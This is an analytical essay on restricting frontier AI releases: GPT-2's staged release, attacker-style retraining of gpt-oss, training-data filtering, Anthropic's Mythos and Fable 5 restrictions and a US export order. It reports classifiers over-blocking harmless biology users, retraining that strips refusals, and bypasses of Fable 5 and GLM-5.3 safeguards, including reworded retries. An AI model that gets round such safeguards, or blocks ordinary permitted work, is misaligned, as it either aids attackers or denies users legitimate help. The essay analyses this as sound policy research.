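*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as a way to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI used some of that time well. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10, and the full model scored 6.91, barely above the 6.72 of the version already public. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies.

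No good defense emerged in that time. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate in real use.

Withholding the larger models made research harder for people outside OpenAI. Only four partner organizations studied those models with the company's help, and the agreements took what Solaiman and colleagues call "extensive negotiation." Everyone else had to wait or build their own. A student in Munich who had replicated GPT-2 decided not to publish after talking to other researchers, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* adds that outside auditors may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results, and suggests that a neutral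 board could choose who gets access.

Each stage was irreversible, but staging let OpenAI learn from a weaker model before it published a stronger one. Staging works only if the developer can keep the stronger model secret. Stability AI also staged the release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering it on the company's own computers before publishing the weights. Someone leaked the weights after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

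### Building the worst version first

By 2025, people had made "uncensored" copies of many open models by retraining them to stop refusing. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, but testing those refusals would have revealed little about what an attacker could do with the weights.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore modified gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed a skilled group with millions of dollars' worth of computing time that could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch. They first trained it to comply with dangerous requests, which reduced refusals almost to zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained one version further in biology, with access to the web, and another on hacking exercises. OpenAI kept both versions private.

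OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for these tests: whether an attacker could bring the model to "High" capability, the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The researchers compared the model with o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, and three open models from Chinese developers.

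| Comparison | Retrained for biology | Retrained for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| With o3 | One point better on one internal test and worse on the others; about equal on SecureBio's tests | Worse on every test |
| With other open models | Slightly ahead overall | Not compared |
| With human experts | Still worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols | No human scores; failed every simulated network attack unless given hints |

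OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model had not reached High. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

This was a much better test than checking whether the public version refused. The comparison with rival open models was unfavorable to gpt-oss, because the researchers did not give the rivals the same extra training and so underestimated how dangerous they could become. But the researchers used a fairly small set of training examples and simple tools, and they did not try to teach gpt-oss the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out.

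The margin below the High threshold was also thin for a release that OpenAI could not reverse. In July, the company had treated ChatGPT agent as High partly because earlier models were already close to the threshold, and gpt-oss roughly matched one of those models on SecureBio's tests. Testing before release covers only the methods known at the time, so someone who finds a better way to retrain models in 2027 can apply it to the weights OpenAI published in 2025.

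### Why waiting does not work

The imminence test assumes that someone can still act when danger comes close. OpenAI could at least read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations and ban her account. Had she run an open model on her own computer, the company would have seen nothing and had no account to ban. The UK government's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once the weights are public, a developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model.

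A developer therefore cannot usefully apply an imminence test to open weights. Because it cannot stop an attack after publishing them, it has to decide before publication, when no attack is close.

A calculation shows how much the ability to change course can be worth. Suppose a model stays useful for three years and brings 10 units of benefit a year. It has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case it also does 100 units of harm a year.

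| Decision | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 30.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Study the model for six months, then publish only if it is safe | 23.8 | 0 | 23.8 |
| Keep it on the company's computers and withdraw it after a month if it is dangerous | 28.5 | 0.4 | 28.1 |

Waiting to publish a safe model loses six months of benefit, while publishing a dangerous one is a mistake that lasts three years. But if the chance of danger in this example were 1 percent, publishing now would score 27 and waiting about 25, so irreversibility alone does not justify holding a model back.

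The example also assumes that six months of study would reveal the danger, and that a company running the model would notice trouble within a month. OpenAI missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account for much longer than that. The example also leaves out benefits that only open weights bring, such as letting a hospital run a model without sending its data to anyone.

### Leaving the knowledge out

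A developer might avoid some of this dilemma by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind with a few hundred steps of retraining or fewer.

The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms common in sensitive biology papers and passed more than 90 percent of them without further checks. The second used a small classifier to determine which of the flagged documents to keep. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

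The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a test about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards had.

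Each of these attempts took only about 17 hours on two processors, so an attacker could run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing time. The fairly harmless collection they used, along with its tests, had cost its makers more than $200,000 to create.

A filtered model can also use a dangerous fact if someone puts a document containing it in the prompt. A second safeguard made this harder, but none of the defenses tested withstood retraining combined with such documents. An attacker who has already found the right document may need the model less, although a capable model could still explain the document or connect it with others. The experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions, so they do not show how well filtering would work on a model that can plan a laboratory project.

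OpenAI had filtered the training data for gpt-oss too, cutting several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that cut, and found similar biology scores, so halving the material evidently did little. This is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter tried to remove all such material.

Researchers have since tried to make it harder to teach a model the dangerous knowledge it lacks. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training that actively suppressed medical knowledge, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters single tokens instead of whole documents,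 which might spare more of the harmless biology around a dangerous passage.

Filtering training data restricts a model even earlier than a classifier does, because the developer decides what to withhold before the model exists. It withholds the same knowledge from a vaccine researcher as from an attacker. The researcher cannot get it back by proving who they are, but can give the model the relevant papers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a closed model could also connect trusted users to a database of the missing material.

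### If someone else has already published

When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it relied partly on the argument that withholding a model seems pointless if an attacker can download an equally good one elsewhere. The argument is reasonable for a single release but dangerous as a general rule, because every developer can truthfully say its model adds only a little to the last one. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could take open models to a dangerous level without any clear jump. OpenAI's question about the High threshold guards against this because the answer does not depend on what rivals have published.

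The objection is also weaker when the model is ahead of everything the public can download. Several groups have measured how long that lead lasts. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects results from an index that combines many benchmarks, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies the same approach to cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

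| Source and date | Ability | How far the best open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Various, public questions | 4 to 6 months |
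| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Various, secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on secret questions suggests that public tests overstate how well open models compare with closed ones, perhaps because open-model developers train on similar material. All of these estimates also use closed models that customers can already buy, so a company with a stronger unreleased model has a longer lead than the table shows.

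None of the figures measures biology on its own, and AISI warns against extending its results to other abilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open Chinese model, had passed Claude Fable 5 in general ability by November 4, about five months after Fable 5 came out. This doesn't show that Kimi is as good as Fable 5 at designing a virus, but Anthropic would be unwise to assume that the biology answers it withheld in June will remain unavailable elsewhere for years.

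Other developers may not be equally careful. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company also called Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI believed that no Chinese lab had publicly done this before. Yet Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but AISI also got past the safeguards on earlier open models with little difficulty.

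### What a few months are worth

A temporary restriction can still save lives. Suppose free access to a model raises the yearly chance of an epidemic that would kill a million people by one in 1,000, until better defenses remove the added risk. Delaying publication by six months would then save 500 lives on average, even though attackers eventually get the model. If a rival publishes an equally dangerous model after two months, the figure falls to about 167, and if one is already public, it falls to zero. The benefit of withholding therefore lasts only as long as the developer's lead.

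A delay is worth more if people use it to prepare. Software companies can find and fix flaws within months, but developing and testing a vaccine usually takes much longer. A lead of three to ten months might be enough for DNA suppliers to improve their checks on orders, but rarely enough to protect a population against a new virus.

Defenders may also want the open model. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, says the company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, and argues that the same tools could stop millions of other attacks. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Their disagreement is about cybersecurity, where attackers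 and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. In biology, a defender with a good model still has to manufacture a countermeasure and distribute it.

Many users of open models need neither skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on phones without a signal. A developer could filter virology out of a model's training data without affecting either group much, but publishing no weights would leave the farmers without a tool that works offline.

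## Claude Mythos Preview: a developer's restriction, then a government's

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and Anthropic wanted these organizations to repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. In June the US government restricted two of Anthropic's next models, and the company switched them off worldwide. Neither Anthropic nor the government had publicly identified an attack carried out with the restricted models.

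### A head start for defenders

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to release the model to the public, but hoped to offer equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards on a weaker model first.

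A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or input that uses it. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. In Linux, the model combined several vulnerabilities to take complete control of a computer.

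Anthropic described these flaws only after the software's developers had fixed them. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, which lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. Outsiders can check such evidence more easily than a company's claims about biological weapons, because a program's maintainers can confirm a flaw in their own code.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting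 off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

Some skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

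The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organizations disclosed serious vulnerabilities at a rate 262 percent above their 2025 baseline. However, Glasswing partners had just received a great deal of free computing to search for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same amount of computing.

The program curl, which transfers data over the internet, was a harder test because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was uncertain, although it seemed to produce fewer false alarms and more accurate assessments of severity than earlier models. The improvement that justified withholding Mythos Preview was therefore mostly in writing exploits.

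Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organizations and expected many rivals to have similar models within six to 12 months. But partners were now finding flaws faster than people could check, report and repair them.

The value of the head start depends on how quickly they make those repairs. Suppose a company has 100 serious flaws and a six-month lead. If it can repair 15 a month, 10 will be left when attackers get a similar model. If it can repair only five a month, 70 will be left. A better tool for finding flaws would only add to the number waiting for repair.

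### Eighteen days offline

In its June 2 announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed safeguards robust enough to release such capabilities generally. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a small number of Glasswing partners could use.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company thought it could do this. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards and gave the classifiers a much larger safety margin than in any earlier model. Anthropic still could not separate good uses from bad ones precisely, so the classifiers blocked more of both, including even requests to look for vulnerabilities, which a defender and an attacker might word identically.

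| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump orders a voluntary system for testing advanced models before release |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off |
| June 23 | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| June 26 | The department lets selected organizations use Mythos 5 again |
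| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

In a private letter on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access either model. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it cut off everyone's access.

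Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department notify a company by letter that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will obtain an item. The department had often sent such letters about computer chips bound for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

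Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. In what has been published so far, he did not claim that they had done so. A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the order. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

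The two sides described this bypass very differently. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would obey the directive but disagreed with it. The company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and said it knew of no bypass that had led to a harmful result.

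Anthropic's statement the same day did not mention the exploit. On June 30 Anthropic acknowledged it but reported that every model it had tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for judging whether either had happened.

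### Whether the bypass justified the order

If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost no extra help, because older models still on sale could write the same code. The government could reply that the code mattered less than what it revealed about the safeguards. Salib makes a similar argument for his buffer zone. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, so preventing misuse depended heavily on the classifiers.

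However, Anthropic had enlarged the safety margin partly so that a small failure would expose only low-risk answers, and it says this failure did just that. Officials could have checked this claim by trying to turn the minor bypass into a serious attack. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

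Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the model's risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the same center's job. If the center had found a serious weakness in June, it is hard to explain why it viewed the original safeguards favorably.

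Like Judge Warren's injunction against *The Progressive*, the order stopped the supply of technical help in advance for fear of what foreign governments would do with it. But Warren heard from physicists on both sides and published his reasons. His "disparity of risk" argument gives Lutnick some support. A government can reverse a mistaken shutdown in days, because the model stays on the company's computers, but it cannot undo an attack on a power grid. Officials could easily have defended a pause of a few days to test the bypass, but eighteen days is much harder to defend when models that could do the same thing stayed online.

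### Legal objections to the order

Critics' main statutory argument was that using a model over the internet is not an export, because the user receives an answer while the model stays on Anthropic's computers. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department took this view of remote access to software. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

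The department can also control the "release" of technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a release must reveal the technology, and that a person who chats with Fable 5 never sees its parameters or source code. The government might answer that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But the regulations do not treat giving someone a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the program.

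Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the government's authority at least plausible, because an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. That theory would let the government restrict dangerous answers. It would justify blocking all other answers only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute. The order was also much broader than the military intelligence rule it cited. That rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals from every country.

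The constitutional objections were less developed. EFF, a digital rights group, compared the order to the export controls on encryption software that it challenged in the 1990s, when courts accepted that computer code can be protected speech. The comparison is imperfect because those cases concerned people who wanted to publish their code, whereas Anthropic keeps its code secret and sells access to its model's answers. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are anyone's speech.

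A First Amendment claim based on the government's motive would avoid that problem. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge found that the Pentagon's measures were unlawful retaliation. EFF suspected that the export order might also be retaliation, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models from other companies.

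But the evidence of a vendetta is mixed. The report that prompted the order came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that two weeks later OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, because the government had asked it to before the release. Anthropic, however, received an order rather than a request, three days after its release.

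Others objected mainly to the process. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, argues that people should be able to know the rules in advance and that the government should treat like cases alike. No published rule specified how serious a bypass had to be before developers had to recall a model. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, and whether other models had the same capability. Kessler later said that letters of this kind do not need the interagency review that license applications get.

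No judge ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued because some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, calling the harm to its business "existential," according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The legal questions are still open, so a future administration could send the same kind of letter.

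### A company's refusal and a government's order

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it declined to sell its own product, and other developers could still sell theirs. Lutnick used the threat of prosecution to stop a willing seller from supplying Fable 5 to customers who were already using it. That difference is reason enough to ask for better evidence and a fairer process from a government than from a developer.

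Companies and officials also have different incentives. A company that holds back a model gives up revenue, although it also gets publicity for how powerful its product is. An official loses no sales by blocking a model, but may be blamed for an attack if the model stays online. Officials are therefore more likely than the company to restrict too much, and a company that is short of money may restrict too little.

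A government has advantages over a developer. It may have secret intelligence about who is planning attacks, it answers to voters, and it can bind every developer at once. Anthropic's restraint could delay attackers only until a rival released a similar model, whereas a law could make rivals wait too. Lutnick gave up this last advantage by restricting only one company. Anthropic wants a statute that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process.

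Anthropic's process was not especially open either. Organizations spent two months lobbying the company for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and they had no right to appeal if it refused.

The two kinds of restriction may also become harder to tell apart. In his June 2 order, President Trump disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Six weeks later, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. A developer that delays a model after hearing this may describe the delay as its own decision, but it has much less freedom to refuse than Anthropic had in April.

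### What defenders lost

Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and developers will need the most advanced security tools. By June it had given roughly 200 organizations access. Everyone else benefits when a partner fixes shared software, such as a web browser, provided they install the update. But no partner has a reason to search for flaws in a hospital's own scheduling program, so the hospital will have had no head start on fixing them when an attacker obtains a similar model.

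This is a serious drawback, and it falls mostly on organizations without the money or contacts to get onto a list. Still, releasing Mythos Preview to hundreds of thousands of users in April would have given some attackers access before even the best-funded companies had repaired the flaws it could exploit. A short delay followed by steady expansion seems a reasonable compromise, if Anthropic expands access before its rivals catch up.

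More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the June order. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who had reviewed the Amazon findings as calling the order "an own goal." The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while testing them.

The order probably did less direct damage to defenders than these critics feared. It did not cover Mythos Preview, which is only modestly weaker than Mythos 5. Fable 5 had already been blocking much security work and passing it to Claude Opus 4.8, which also stayed available. Customers such as Legion, who had nothing to do with hacking, lost more.

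### Between the repair and the update

A published repair can also help attackers. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a roadmap to the bug. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw, and attack machines whose owners have not updated. A model that reads code well makes that comparison faster.

Suppose researchers use an AI model to find a critical flaw in a programming language that runs millions of websites, and the language's developers release a patch on a Monday. An attacker might use a similar model, with the same skill at finding flaws, to turn that patch into a working exploit by Tuesday, before many site owners have updated.

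Withholding Mythos Preview would not prevent such an attack if other companies' models could do both jobs. Even if every company refused to help the researchers, the public would not necessarily be safer, because the flaw would stay in the language until someone else found it, possibly a criminal who would tell nobody.

An imminence test would leave the developer very little time to act in this example. If the developer waited for signs of an attack before restricting help with exploits, it would probably act only after the first break-ins.

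### Finding flaws without exploiting them

Anthropic has since loosened the restriction on its public models. Fable 5 blocked both searching for vulnerabilities and writing exploits. Its successor, Fable 5.1, allows the search but still blocks exploit development. This change fits Epoch AI's evidence that older models were already good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting them. It also lets a small company search its own code without applying for permission.

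The new line still makes defenders' work harder, because a working exploit is the best proof that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at producing exploits. A volunteer who maintains a program may therefore get a list of possible flaws from Fable 5.1 without the working exploits that would show which to fix first. Checking suspected flaws was already a bottleneck in June.

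Security professionals who need more can apply for trusted access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which originally reduced the safeguards on the company's Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026, Anthropic divided the program into three levels of access and added Mythos 5.1. Glasswing partners moved into one of the levels. The company has also set aside $35 million in credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers secure their software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

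Vetting people may work better in cybersecurity than in biology. A company can often prove that it owns the software it wants to attack, which is much stronger evidence of a harmless purpose than anything a biologist could write in a prompt. Independent researchers who look for flaws in other people's software can't offer that proof, so until Anthropic approves them, their requests for an exploit look the same as a criminal's.

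## Claude Fable 5: blocking almost all biology questions, then narrowing the block

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions, for all users. A classifier sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that lacked the reasoning ability to complete the riskiest ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude told users when this happened. A student with a homework question probably still got a good answer from the older model, but a biologist who wanted the new model for research was no better off than before the launch.

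Until then Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it was blocking many more because it had become concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, and because its models were getting better at real scientific work.

In one of its tests, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Although Anthropic had not trained them for this task, models of Fable 5's class beat specialized protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. But shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result is an early warning and doesn't prove that Fable 5 could design a pathogen.

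### Releasing the model before finishing the filter

Anthropic later explained that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. A delay would not have helped biologists, who would have had no Fable 5 at all, and would also have kept the model from programmers and accountants. Not counting the export-control shutdown, Fable 5 was available for about six weeks before Anthropic narrowed the biology block, so waiting until then to release it would have deprived everyone else of roughly six weeks of use.

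This is a good argument for a temporary block. It weakens the longer the block lasts, because a company that can sell a model with biology questions blocked has less reason to hurry than one that cannot sell the model at all.

Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards, including those against hacking, triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That average is a poor guide to how often biologists were blocked. If 4 percent of sessions concerned biology, the classifier could have interrupted every one of them while the overall rate stayed below 5 percent.

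Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that the rerouting drew an immediate backlash from AI researchers at launch. Over the following weeks, users complained that harmless questions triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quotes an observer who joked in August that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made."

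### Where the classifier draws the line

Anthropic calls the classifier's written rules a constitution. It develops training data from these rules so that the classifier learns to sort requests not listed in them.

The company also decides how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100. A question about a blood test might score 10, one about growing a virus for a vaccine 60, and a request to make a virus spread more easily 95. If the classifier blocks everything above 50, only the blood test question gets an answer. A developer might lower the threshold to 30 for a safety margin, so that a dangerous request disguised well enough to score 40 is still blocked. The classifier would then also block every harmless question that scored between 30 and 50. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic had in effect set the threshold close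 to zero.

Over several weeks Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. On August 7 it announced that fallbacks on biology questions had dropped by about 85 percent in its testing. Fable 5 would now usually explain a lab result, discuss symptoms, teach a student or help a doctor with clinical work. By then Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology.

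Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked because Anthropic considers them dual-use. The company cites captopril, which treats high blood pressure, as an example of a useful drug with a dangerous origin. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A chemist doing similar work today would need to ask about toxins and molecular design, so Fable 5 would pass many of those questions to Opus 5.

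A developer can reduce false positives by making the classifier better at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones, or by raising the boundary for blocking, which also lets more disguised requests through. Anthropic says it moved the boundary and the classifier got better at subtle distinctions, but outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed. The company verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Its announcement does not include the share of dangerous requests the classifier missed before or after the change. Publishing examples of these failures would help attackers, but they would learn very little from a single overall rate.

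### Ten attackers in ten million questions

When attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks more harmless people than attackers. Suppose ten million people each ask one biology question, and ten of them are malicious. The classifier catches 95 percent of the malicious questions and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. It blocks nine or ten attackers and about 100,000 harmless users, so about one in 10,500 blocked users is malicious.

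These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many attackers use chatbots. The table shows what happens if the developer then changes the classifier.

| Malicious questions caught | Harmless questions blocked | Harmless users blocked | Attackers blocked, on average | Fall in fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 100,000 | 9.5 | (starting point) |
| 95% | 0.15% | 15,000 | 9.5 | 85% |
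| 60% | 0.15% | 15,000 | 6 | 85% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 99% |

Lowering the false-positive rate from 1 percent to 0.15 percent means the classifier blocks 85,000 fewer harmless users. Even at 0.01 percent, it would block about a hundred harmless users for every attacker.

Anthropic reported a fall in fallbacks, which include every question the classifier blocks, rightly or wrongly. The false-positive rate, by contrast, is the share of harmless questions it blocks. Because nearly all users are harmless, the number of fallbacks barely changes when the classifier misses more attackers. In the example, fallbacks fall by 85 percent whether the new classifier catches 95 percent of malicious questions or only 60 percent. The reported fall therefore benefits ordinary users but is almost no evidence about safety.

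The figure also depends on which questions Anthropic tested and what it compared them with. If almost all biology questions fell back at launch, and the test questions were typical, about 15 percent would still fall back after an 85 percent cut. That would be 1.5 million out of ten million, far more than in the example. Many would come from scientists in virology or toxicology. Anthropic counts those blocks as correct, though most of the scientists presumably mean no harm.

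A block that stops 10,500 harmless users for every attacker is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose the 100,000 harmless users lose ten minutes each, or about 17,000 hours in total, and each attacker would have had a one in a million chance of killing a million people. Blocking the attackers would save nine or ten lives on average, which most people would think worth the lost time. The comparison is much closer if some of those users are developing drugs, because people can die waiting for a delayed treatment.

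Attackers can also try again. If every rewording had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker would need about 20 attempts for each answer. Someone who needed 30 answers would make about 600 requests, and the classifier would block about 570 of them, which anyone reviewing the account would easily notice. Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, even from business customers, partly to detect attacks that span many requests. But a skilled attacker would soon learn which wordings work, and could divide the attempts among many accounts.

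### The limits Anthropic hid from users

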